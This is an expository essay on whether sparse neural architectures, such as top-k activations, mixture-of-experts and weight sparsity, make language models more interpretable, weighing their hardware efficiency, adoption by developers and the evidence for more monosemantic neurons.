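# Arguing for interpretable sparse architectures without relying on efficiency gains

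## Background: superposition, sparsity and the interpretability tax

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Engineers choose its structure and training data, but training sets its billions of numerical weights, and nobody can understand them just by reading them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those weights compute.

Sparse architectures are designed to keep most of a model's units, sub-networks or connections inactive or at zero, in the hope that people can understand the few that remain. Some of these designs reduce the compute needed to run a model, but others increase it so much that their use has to be justified by the understanding they provide.

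### Neurons, features and polysemantic neurons

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix to get a longer one, applies a simple activation function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. One of the simplest activation functions is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron is one entry of the longer vector.

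A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is French". A neuron that responds to only one feature is monosemantic. Because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, it is reasonable to hope that neurons will be monosemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reports that some image models have many monosemantic neurons, including curve detectors, but that they seem rare in large language models. Most neurons in these language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the example of a single neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

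When neurons are polysemantic, researchers can't list a model's features by listing its neurons, or read the weight between two neurons as a relation between two features. They could do both if each neuron were monosemantic.

### How superposition works

Under the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a model has more features to represent than dimensions to represent them in. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) compares more than fifty thousand tokens, before counting abstract concepts, with a hidden space of at most a few thousand dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, so if every feature needed its own, the model would have to leave most features out.

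Two facts allow a network to represent more features than it has dimensions. First, most features are absent from most text, so few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about people as obscure as themselves, whose names presumably turn up far less than once in a million tokens. Second, if directions may be slightly off perpendicular, the number that fits into n dimensions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each feature a direction nearly perpendicular to the others, and it can tolerate the overlap because few features are active together. The overlap still causes interference, because when one feature is active, the readings for every feature that overlaps with it shift too.

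Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to work through by hand. The network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then tries to recover the list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With W = [1, −1] and b = 0, it represents two features in one dimension. If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then h = 0.8 and Wᵀh gives 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so the network recovers both features correctly. If both features are active at 0.8, they cancel and the network outputs zero for each. But if each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only 0.25% of inputs, or one in 39 of those with any active feature. The network makes errors only on those inputs.

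The nonlinear step is essential here. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this two-feature case every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but that with a ReLU the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features get rarer.

With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the outcome depended on how often the features were absent:

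| Features absent | What the toy network stored |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important features, at right angles; the other three dropped |
| 80% of the time | Four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions; the fifth dropped |
| 90% of the time | All five, as the corners of a pentagon |

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so one feature active at strength 1 gives a reading of 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on each of the two opposite features. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a slightly negative bias b reduces the positive ones. If two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, each reads only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62. This is the worst case of interference, and the network benefits from the arrangement overall only because such inputs are rare.

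More width still lowers the loss (the training error) even after the model represents every feature. In the same toy model, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that the loss then grows roughly with the square of the number of active features and falls in inverse proportion to the width.

It is less certain how much of this carries over to real language models. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that superposition is occurring, because they have another possible cause. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can store its features at right angles to each other and still have polysemantic neurons, if the feature directions don't line up with the neurons.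 For example, two features at 45 degrees to two neurons will each activate both, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### What removing superposition should cost

If superposition lets a model behave like a larger one, removing it at a fixed size should make the model worse. Elhage and colleagues found superposition easy to remove in toy networks. They suggest penalising the total size of the hidden activations, which in effect discards features below some level of importance and raises the loss. For a real model with a fixed number of neurons, they expected "a large performance cost". A forum post, *Interpretability isn’t Free*, argues that extra neurons would fill up as well, because training can always find finer concepts that lower the loss a little. The post presents this as an intuition that nobody has formalised.

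The inference does not hold strictly. In a well-trained model, slightly more or less superposition should make almost no difference to the loss, so, as Elhage and colleagues remark in a footnote, a developer should be able to remove a small amount with little effect on performance. Where rotation is the cause, realigning the features with the neurons need not use any capacity. "Fixed size" can also mean either a fixed number of neurons or a fixed amount of compute. A model with n shared neurons might match a model with several times as many dedicated ones, and whether the second takes more compute to run depends on whether the hardware has to compute the idle neurons, which is why sparse architectures are relevant.

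### Activation, expert and weight sparsity

Features are sparse in text because most topics are absent from most sentences. Whether the model itself is sparse is a design decision, and sparse models can take quite different forms.

Activation sparsity limits how many neurons are nonzero on any one token but leaves every connection in place. For example, in an MLP with 10,000 neurons, a top-k activation might keep the 100 largest values on the word "Paris" and set the other 9,900 to zero, then keep a different 100 on the next word.

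Expert sparsity switches whole blocks of a network on or off. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer might contain 64 separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to two of them, leaving the other 62 inactive for that token. A German token goes to one pair, for example, and a token from a chemistry paper to another. The features inside a chosen expert may still be as entangled as in a dense layer.

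Weight sparsity removes the same connections for every input. A neuron in an ordinary MLP is connected to every entry of the incoming vector. In the sparsest models from OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a handful of connections. These models also have mild activation sparsity, with one activation in four nonzero. The paper calls mixture-of-experts models weight-dense, since nearly all the weights inside the experts are nonzero. A dense model, in the ordinary sense, has nearly all its weights nonzero and no limit on how many activations are nonzero.

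### Intrinsic and post hoc interpretability

Interpretability researchers want a sparse basis, which is a set of units, each ideally with one meaning, of which any input activates only a few. They can try to build it into the model or look for it afterwards. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the ACL conference, calls a method intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the model's own computation path, so that modifying them directly alters the output. A post hoc method analyses a finished model from outside. For example, deleting an expert from a mixture-of-experts model changes its answers, but deleting a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the original model's activations, does not affect the original model.

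An ordinary polysemantic neuron lies on the computation path, but it fails the second half of the criterion because nobody can say what it means. According to the same survey, sparsity does not guarantee clear meaning, so having few active parts is not enough to make an architecture interpretable.

The usual argument for the intrinsic approach is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the model performs. A post hoc tool approximates the model and may leave something out. Intrinsic designs have a version of this problem too. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe an internal variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The variable is part of the computation, and changing it has the predicted effect, but the label is misleading. They therefore ask that labelled variables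 be part of the computation, have accurate descriptions, and account for a stated share of the prediction, with the remainder reported.

### The interpretability tax

The interpretability tax is the extra compute, lost capability or delay that a developer accepts to get a model that is easier to understand. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a constraint on learning, which gives the idea a simple form. Let H be the set of all models a developer could train and H_I the subset that counts as interpretable. Then

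min over H_I of the training loss ≥ min over H of the training loss,

because the best member of a subset cannot beat the best member of the whole. The gap between the two sides is the tax in its simplest version. The inequality guarantees less than it seems to. It concerns training data, and on new data a constrained model sometimes does better because it has less room to fit noise. It also assumes that training finds the best model in each set. A reply to *Interpretability isn’t Free* suggests that a model made of modules with clear interfaces might be easier to optimise, in which case the constraint could pay for itself.

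Some researchers doubt that the tax has to be large, or has to exist. Barbiero (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability an artefact of model design, and claims that some interpretable language models match their opaque equivalents. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, trained models with and without a component that routes predictions through labelled concepts. They found a small penalty that stayed fixed over three orders of magnitude of compute. Their 8-billion-parameter model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. The company has an interest in these results. The comparison with and without the component is the better evidence, because the open models differ from the company's own in much more than interpretability.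 But that comparison tested labelled concepts, so it is only weak evidence of how large the tax would be for weight or activation sparsity.

The phrase "interpretability tax" has a second meaning. The writer Gwern, whom the forum post quotes, used it to ask whether pressure for readable neurons drives the real computation somewhere out of sight. Developers could then have false confidence even if the model lost no performance.

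### The three positions

The efficiency route relies on commercial pressure for cheaper models to bring in sparse architectures. Its best argument comes from Elhage and colleagues, who observe that the real constraint on a model is arithmetic operations, and that the number of neurons matters only because of the operations they require. If a model spent computation only on the neurons that fire, a neuron shared between French text and date formats could split into two dedicated neurons without using more computation, since each would fire only for its own feature. The interference between the two features would then disappear. Mixture-of-experts models already go part of the way, because idle experts use no computation. If this is right, competition over price also pushes models away from superposition. Nobody would have to persuade laboratories to give anything up, and the models people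 use would be readable.

The independent case for a sparse architecture is that it is worth having even if it is no more efficient. At present nobody can show that a model will never deceive its users. A complete list of a model's features might support claims of the kind Elhage and colleagues have in mind, such as that no feature for deception takes part in certain circuits. Token prices do not reflect the value of such claims, so a developer who considers only cost will choose the fastest form of sparsity, whether or not it is interpretable. Waiting until after training to make a model interpretable may be too late because, as Madsen and colleagues argue, ordinary training does not encourage interpretable internal representations. On this view, an interpretability tax is a normal part of making models safe, though developers will try to keep it low, as Anthropic did with the SoLU activation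 function. Even a weak model without superposition would be useful to researchers, who could treat its known features as ground truth when they study ordinary models.

Post hoc interpretation changes neither a model's architecture nor its performance. The developer trains the best model available, and researchers then use dictionary learning, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, to re-express its activations as combinations of many directions, with few active at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which extracts features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, credits the toy-model work with prompting these efforts. If the superposition hypothesis is true, the features are already present in the ordinary model and the task is to decode them. Mathematical results on decoding are encouraging. Shi and colleagues report that a decoder that searches for sparse solutions needs a layer width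 roughly proportional to the number of active features, while a single linear map needs nearly the square of that number. These tools also work on existing models, including the most capable ones, and researchers can improve the tools without retraining the models.

Elhage and colleagues also describe a hybrid of these approaches, in which the developer changes the model enough to reduce superposition and then decodes what remains.

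## Which kinds of sparsity commercial efficiency rewards

Relying on efficiency gains to spread interpretable architectures works only if developers adopt sparse designs to save money and those designs turn out to be interpretable. Adoption is easier to check. For each kind of sparsity, one can check whether skipping work reduces running time on developers' own chips at the number of simultaneous users they serve, and whether anyone has released a model that uses it. Counting arithmetic operations isn't enough, because a chip can take longer to do fewer operations.

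### Why scattered zeros save little time

Developers train and serve large models mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU keeps the model's weights in a large, comparatively slow memory and moves them in blocks to a small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units. On Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, specialised units called Tensor Cores then multiply whole blocks, or tiles, at once. In an appendix to their paper on weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI put the speed of the H100's Tensor Cores at about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second (TFLOPs) and that of the rest of the chip at about 60 TFLOPs. A calculation that can't use the Tensor Cores therefore has a peak speed about a sixteenth as high.

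In ordinary dense matrix multiplication, a zero inside a tile takes as long to process as any other number. The chip saves time only if it can skip the whole tile, which scattered zeros almost never allow. OpenAI describes Tensor Core instructions that handle tiles of up to 128 by 256 entries. Even if only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the positions are random, a tile of that size contains about 33 nonzero weights on average, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in 100 trillion.

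A developer could use the slower general-purpose units, called CUDA cores, which can fetch weights one at a time. Based only on the speeds of the two kinds of unit, a perfect sparse routine would match dense multiplication when about 6% of the weights were nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that the CUDA cores were more efficient only when fewer than 1% were nonzero, presumably because fetching scattered values takes extra time. Even this test favors sparsity, because it compares the sparse routine with a dense multiplication of the same, mostly empty matrix. A developer would compare the sparse model with a smaller dense model that performs equally well, and on that comparison OpenAI's weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient.

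Nvidia's hardware supports one regular pattern of weight sparsity, called 2:4, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The speed-up can't exceed 2x, and the OpenAI team generally got less. The pattern also leaves up to half the connections in place, so a neuron with 2,048 inputs could keep 1,024 of them, whereas the neurons in OpenAI's sparsest models have only a handful.

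Different hardware might narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues doubt that it could eliminate it. A chip that sends individual weights to individual arithmetic circuits needs extra wiring, so it can't fit as many of those circuits into the same area as a chip built for dense blocks. They conclude that weight-sparse models of their kind can never run these basic routines as efficiently as dense ones. They based this conclusion on chip layout and did not build a chip to test it, but they had strong reason to hope for the opposite answer.

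### Why top-k activations help most with one user

Activation sparsity saves time differently, by reducing memory traffic. When a model writes for a single user, it produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the weights of every neuron it uses. The chip uses each weight only once per fetch, and fetching takes longer than multiplying, so memory traffic limits the speed. If the neurons that a top-k activation will set to zero can be identified in advance, the chip can skip fetching their weights.

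Commercial services rarely work this way. They process tokens from many users together, in a batch, so that one fetch of the weights serves everyone. The chip can then leave a neuron's weights in memory only if no token in the batch needs that neuron. Suppose each token activates a share p of the neurons, independently of the other tokens. A batch of B tokens then activates a share

1 − (1 − p)^B

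of them. With p = 5%, the saving disappears quickly:

| Tokens in the batch | Neurons that at least one token activates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 16 | 56% |
| 32 | 81% |
| 64 | 96% |

Real activations are correlated, which slows this growth. Two tokens from French legal texts will activate some of the same neurons, and a few neurons fire on almost everything. *Deja Vu* (2023), which describes an early system for skipping inactive neurons, reports that the number of active neurons grows less than proportionally with the batch, and infers that a minority of neurons account for most activations. The slower growth alone is weak evidence for that, because it also occurs with independent tokens (eight of them activate 34% of neurons in the example above, not 40%).

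Other measurements suggest that correlation delays the loss without preventing it. *Polar Sparsity* (Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues, 2025) measured how many neurons a batch activates in OPT-66B, an older model. The early layers, where an average token activates under 1% of neurons, stayed sparse even in large batches, but the deeper layers became dense. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) measured how many activations could be ignored at a fixed level of error. In one weight matrix of Llama-2-7B, the method could ignore roughly 60% of them for a single user, but only about 38% with a batch of four.

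Each user has a separate cache of earlier text, so skipping an attention head for one user saves memory traffic regardless of which heads other users need. Shrestha and colleagues used this to raise the throughput of batched generation by up to 2.2 times. A developer looking for savings in a busy data centre therefore has more reason to skip attention heads than neurons.

Batching preserves one saving, the reduction in arithmetic, because each token still needs only its own few neurons even when the chip has to fetch the whole layer. This saving is useful on an ordinary processor (CPU). *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper on a model with top-k activations, measures throughput on a 16-core CPU when a long prompt is processed in chunks of different sizes. Going from one token per chunk to two barely raised throughput, because the two tokens shared few active neurons.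 The advantage over an ordinary model was largest at one token per chunk, and large again above about eight, where arithmetic had become the bottleneck.

On a GPU, the tile problem reduces the same saving. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Sakana AI and Nvidia, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues show that a developer can recover part of it. They trained models of up to 2 billion parameters with ReLU activations and a mild penalty on activation size, which left over 99% of neurons at zero. They then wrote GPU routines that pack the nonzero values together as each tile is finished and process each token using only the neurons active for it. On H100s, with batches, the 2-billion-parameter model ran 20.5% faster and trained 21.9% faster than its ordinary counterpart, with an average accuracy of 48.8% compared with 49.1%. The gains grew with model size,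 and the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, trained slightly slower than its ordinary counterpart.

This is the best available evidence that activation sparsity can speed up batched computation, and it rules out a flat claim that it can't. But the gain is small given how sparse the activations are. To find the active neurons, the routines must fully compute one of the three matrices in each MLP. If MLPs do 80% of a model's arithmetic, the share Cetin and colleagues cite for larger models, then skipping almost all of the other two matrices should leave about 47% of the work and more than double the speed, whereas the measured gain was a fifth. It is unknown whether the gain would keep growing in models hundreds of times larger.

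### Why experts survive batching

Experts seem at first to have the same problem as neurons. If each token goes to 4 of 128 experts, independently of the other tokens, the chip has to fetch about 87% of the experts for a batch of 64 tokens.

An expert, unlike a single neuron, is a dense block of weights. Suppose the system processes 4,096 tokens together and the router spreads them evenly, so that each expert receives 128. The system gathers each expert's tokens into one matrix and multiplies it by the expert's weights in ordinary dense tiles on the Tensor Cores. Almost every expert runs, but each runs on only one token in 32, so the system still does less arithmetic. Gathering the tokens that need a single neuron would give the Tensor Cores only one column of weights to work on. *SVDP* (2026), a paper on predicting which neurons a model will need, notes that expert sparsity outperforms neuron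 sparsity once batching makes arithmetic the bottleneck.

Developers can therefore add experts without much extra arithmetic per token. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, a report from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), give a simplified account for a model with N experts, of which each token uses K:

total parameters = P_always + N × P_expert

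active parameters = P_always + K × P_expert

P_expert is the size of one expert, and P_always is the combined size of attention and the other parts that every token uses. Raising N makes the model larger, but only raising K increases the compute per token.

Some costs do follow the total size. Idle experts take up memory, and in training the system has to store and update all of them. Routing takes time as well, and uneven routing produces small batches that use the hardware poorly. Tao and colleagues compare the GPU-hours that the two kinds of model need to reach the same quality:

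GPU-hours (experts) / GPU-hours (dense) = (F_experts / F_dense) × (R_dense / R_experts)

The GPU-hours a model needs equal the useful operations required divided by the number the system completes per GPU-hour. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a mixture-of-experts model needs half the operations of a dense one. It might reach the target only 1.08 times as fast on poorly matched software, but 1.67 times as fast on well-matched software. Ai2's older training software, built for dense models, slowed down as the team added experts, even though the useful work per token hardly changed, and the team replaced much of that software. Even the kind of sparsity that suits GPUs best saves money only after a good deal of engineering, and a developer who has already paid for that engineering has a reason to stay with experts.

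### What developers have released

Expert sparsity has plainly passed the adoption test among openly documented models. Tao and colleagues compiled the developers' own parameter counts for 20 mixture-of-experts models released from 2023 to 2026, including these:

| Model | Year | Routed experts used per token | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) | 2023 | 2 of 8 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 27.7% |
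| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 8 of 256 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2025 | 4 of 128 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B (Google) | 2026 | 8 of 128 | 25 billion | 3.8 billion | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 6 of 384 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2026 | 16 of 896 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

The shares are approximate because developers round their figures and count parameters differently. The list also contains only mixture-of-experts models, so we can't use it to estimate what fraction of all new models use experts. But it shows that some of the largest open models use them, and that no one had to make a safety case for doing so.

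Within model families, the active share has mostly fallen. It fell from 5.5% in DeepSeek-V3 to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from 9.4% to 4.3% between two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. In Moonshot's models it rose, from 3.2% in Kimi K2.5 to 3.7% in Kimi K3. Experts have also become smaller and more numerous. *MoRE* (2026), a paper on more efficient routing, finds the same trend in its survey of leading models. At the limit, every neuron would be its own expert, which is how You and colleagues describe their top-k design. Developers have a reason to stop well before that point, because smaller experts mean smaller tiles, which GPUs process less efficiently.

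Activation sparsity has a much less steady record. Early language models had it without being designed for it. According to Shrestha and colleagues, models with ReLU activations often set more than 90% of their MLP neurons' outputs to zero. Developers then switched to smoother activation functions for what Cetin and colleagues call minor but consistent benefits. These functions rarely give an exact zero, so most of the natural sparsity was lost.

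Google's Spark Transformer deliberately reintroduces activation sparsity. A layer can't normally know which neurons will be in the top k until it has computed all of them, which loses much of the saving in computation. The Spark Transformer therefore uses 1,024 of the input vector's 2,304 entries to estimate each neuron's score, keeps the top 8%, and does the rest of the calculation only for those neurons. Sorting thousands of scores is slow on accelerators, and a standard top-k routine slowed training more than tenfold. The Spark Transformer avoids sorting by treating the scores as normally distributed. It calculates their mean and standard deviation and keeps the scores above a threshold, which for 8% is about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean.

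With an input vector of length d, m neurons and k of them active, the arithmetic per token in an MLP falls from about 4dm operations to about dm + 3dk. When k is 8% of m, this is a 3.2-fold reduction. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model using the recipe for Google's Gemma 2 and reported a quality loss of about 0.9%. Serving one user at a time, the model generated text 1.35 to 1.79 times as fast on a 16-core CPU, and 1.25 to 1.40 times as fast on an Nvidia T4, a low-end GPU. Those figures include the effect of a second form of sparsity, which lets each token attend to at most 256 earlier tokens. With long prompts, most of the gain on the CPU came from attention, not the neurons.

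Google uses the method in Gemma 3n, a small released model built for phones and laptops. Hugging Face's *Gemma3n* documentation lists activation sparsity with statistical top-k among the model's features. The default configuration aims for 95% zeros in the first ten layers and sets no target for the others. Activation sparsity should help most on such devices, according to the batch calculation, because a phone usually serves one person.

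Google may have dropped the feature in Gemma 4. Meta's notes on that model, written for its fairseq2 software library, describe ordinary gated MLPs with a smooth activation function and list no top-k step. This is only a hint, because another company's notes can leave things out.

Weight sparsity has the weakest record. Shrestha and colleagues report that sparsity and pruning, which deletes weights from a trained model, still see limited use in production because irregular memory access uses hardware inefficiently and the methods transfer poorly between workloads.

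OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the architecture of their most capable closed models. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b shows that the company builds mixture-of-experts models, but it doesn't show whether its closed models use experts or how sparse they are. Developers of closed models buy similar chips and face similar costs, so expert sparsity is a reasonable guess, but a guess is a poor basis for a safety plan.

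### How far to rely on sparsity chosen for speed

Companies did not need to be persuaded to adopt mixture-of-experts models, because the models were efficient. The models spread through competing companies in several countries within about three years, at a scale that no interpretability team could have paid for. A laboratory that adopts sparsity to save money also has no reason to see it as a burden or look for exemptions.

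But a developer who adopts sparsity for speed can drop it when another design is faster or produces a slightly better model. In the clearest case, developers switched away from ReLU for a small gain in quality and lost sparsity that researchers might have wanted to keep. Developers had no strong efficiency reason to object, because batching had already made that sparsity hard to exploit. A top-k model that makes sense on a phone also loses most of its advantage if the developer moves the work to a data centre. Better GPU routines could make sparsity more attractive, and the results from Sakana AI and Nvidia make that more plausible than it was. In either case, developers would choose the design that suited their hardware, and researchers who had built their tools around the old design would have to start again.

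Efficiency also gives developers little reason to make a model as sparse as a researcher might want. In the Spark Transformer, going from 8% of neurons active to 1% would raise the saving in MLP arithmetic only from a factor of 3.2 to a factor of 3.9, because the arithmetic used to estimate which neurons to activate doesn't shrink. In the paper's experiments, quality held steady between 5% and 10% and suffered at 3%. A developer who cares only about efficiency would have little reason to go below 5%, even if the model became easier to understand at 1%.

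## Whether sparsity adopted for speed makes neurons readable

Developers have adopted expert sparsity, but there is much weaker evidence that it makes models easier to understand.

Researchers can mean three different things when they report that sparsity helped. The model may have fewer active units, which can be measured by counting nonzero values. Its units may be more readable, meaning that a person can describe what makes a neuron fire and the description holds on new text. Or its computation may be more traceable, meaning that a researcher can follow how units in one layer affect units in the next, through to the output. Readable units don't necessarily make the computation traceable, since a researcher can know that a neuron fires on French text without knowing which later neurons it affects.

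A neuron that is rarely active may still be polysemantic. *Turbo Sparse* (2024), a paper on making models faster by zeroing activations, compared the dense model Mistral with Mixtral, its mixture-of-experts counterpart, and found activations clustered near zero in both. It infers that every neuron in an expert has a different function, but it measured only how active the neurons were.

### Why training can favour a polysemantic neuron

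The Anthropic paper *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) argues that sparsity can remove superposition and still leave neurons polysemantic. The argument depends on language models being trained to minimise cross-entropy loss, which is measured in nats. For each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

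Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. Feature A is present on 5% of inputs, and token a always follows it. Feature B is present on another 5%, and token b always follows it. On the remaining 90%, the next token is equally likely to be any of 1,000 others. Superposition is impossible in this model because one on/off neuron provides no overlapping directions in which to store features.

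| | Neuron fires on A only | Neuron fires on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on A | 0 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Loss on B | ln 19 = 2.94 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Loss on other inputs | 6.96 | ln 1,000 = 6.91 |
| Average loss | 6.41 | 6.29 |

If the neuron fires only on A, the model's prediction of a is perfect, but it can't distinguish B from everything else. When the neuron is off, the model gives b a probability of 5/95. If the neuron fires on both features, the model gives a and b a probability of one half each. Its predictions on A get worse, but those on B improve so much that the average loss falls by 0.13 nats. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues' example has four equally common features, and the loss falls from about 0.8 to 0.7 nats when the neuron covers two of them.

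The preference doesn't stop at two features. In this example, the neuron lowers the loss by the amount of information in its on/off state. If it fires on a share q of inputs, that is

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

which is 0.20 nats at 5%, 0.33 at 10% and 0.42 at 15%. It keeps rising until the neuron fires on half of all inputs. As long as each new feature predicts its own token, the model gains by adding it to the same neuron.

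With two neurons, one for A and one for B, the average loss is 6.22, lower than with a shared neuron. The pressure to share neurons therefore comes from having more useful features than neurons. Language models probably normally have this shortage, though experts should make it less severe by adding neurons for little extra compute.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic also tested the idea on trained models. They tried several ways of making activations sparse during training, including allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. They report that this eliminated superposition but did not produce cleanly interpretable neurons, a result that helped turn Anthropic towards dictionary learning. They describe these experiments in a few sentences and give no scores, so it is hard to judge how far the neurons fell short of being interpretable. They conclude that architectural changes can't produce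 *fully* monosemantic language models. This doesn't rule out large improvements, such as those that Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured in a small language model with top-k activations.

Polysemantic neurons may not arise only from a shortage of neurons. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which they arose as a side effect of the penalty used to encourage sparsity, or of noise in the neurons.

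### Superposition in toy mixture-of-experts models

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) extended Anthropic's toy model to experts, each with a few hidden dimensions of its own. In the main comparison, every network had 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total. One network was dense, and the others divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts and used 1, 2 or 5 experts per input.

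The team measured superposition as the number of features represented per dimension, where anything above one means that features must overlap. This ratio was highest in the dense network and fell as the number of experts rose, because features that the router sends to different experts can't interfere with each other. Each feature competes only with the others in its own expert. Superposition rose as features became rarer, as it did in the dense toy networks of Elhage and colleagues.

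The share of active experts stayed between 20% and 25% in this comparison, so the results are evidence about the number of experts, not the share that is active. A smaller experiment with two or three features and one active expert did vary that share, and most experts again stored features with less overlap than the dense network did.

Chaudhari and colleagues suggest in their abstract that this kind of sparsity may make models more interpretable without sacrificing performance. In their main comparison, the dense network had a lower loss at every level of feature sparsity, by roughly 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. However, the experts used only four or five dimensions per input, while the dense network used all 20.

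The team states that by "more monosemantic" it means less superposition, and that it did not try to align features with neurons. The neurons could therefore still be polysemantic, so this kind of monosemanticity is not enough for a person reading neurons. Less superposition should help readability, but the team did not measure readability or traceability.

Even by the study's own definition, most of the capacity stayed entangled. A larger test used 100 networks, each with ten experts of ten dimensions. With ordinary random initialisation, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature monosemantically, and only 14 represented more than two. On average, each expert represented 0.7 features monosemantically.

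These toy networks also don't provide evidence against Anthropic's objection, because they minimise squared error instead of cross-entropy. Bricken and colleagues point out that under squared error a monosemantic neuron can do at least as well as a polysemantic one.

### Neurons in models built for speed

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested released language models that developers had made sparse for commercial reasons. It compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, such as "this token is a verb" or "this token is inside a LaTeX fraction".

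They used a method called k-sparse probing. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which matched it. Within an MLP or expert, they found the k neurons whose average activation differed most between matching and non-matching tokens, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. They scored the classifier with F1, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and has a perfect score of 1. If a single neuron is enough for a high score, the concept isn't spread over many neurons.

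Experts often came close to their best score with one neuron, while dense models usually needed more than one. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8 experts, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the industry's move towards sparser routing is also making models more monosemantic.

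If that were right, it would be close to what the efficiency route promises. But the comparison favours experts in ways that make the size of the effect impossible to read off. For every concept, the team trained a probe on each layer of a dense model and on each expert in each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, and kept the best result. Multiplying layers by experts gives the number of candidates:

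| Model | Experts used per token | Candidates per concept |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 |
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | – | 36 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 256 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 |

The best of 6,144 candidates will tend to beat the best of 36 even if the individual neurons are no cleaner. The number of candidates also rises with routing sparsity in these models, so it could produce some of the trend that the paper attributes to sparsity.

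The router causes a further problem, because the team tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. They acknowledge that the router had already acted as a coarse filter. They balanced the tokens before this filtering, so the tokens that reach an expert may no longer be balanced. If 90% of them fit the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron, and keeping only the best expert favours such cases. A high score also doesn't show that the neuron responds to nothing else, since one that fires on verbs and on a few rare chemical names would easily pass the verb test.

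*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) repeated the probing and again found that mixture-of-experts models scored higher than dense models with similar active parameters. It chose the best expert and filtered tokens in the same way, so it doesn't resolve either problem. Korznikov and colleagues, citing other work, say instead that the units in mixture-of-experts models remain polysemantic. Comparing the scores of randomly chosen neurons in a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model would give much better evidence.

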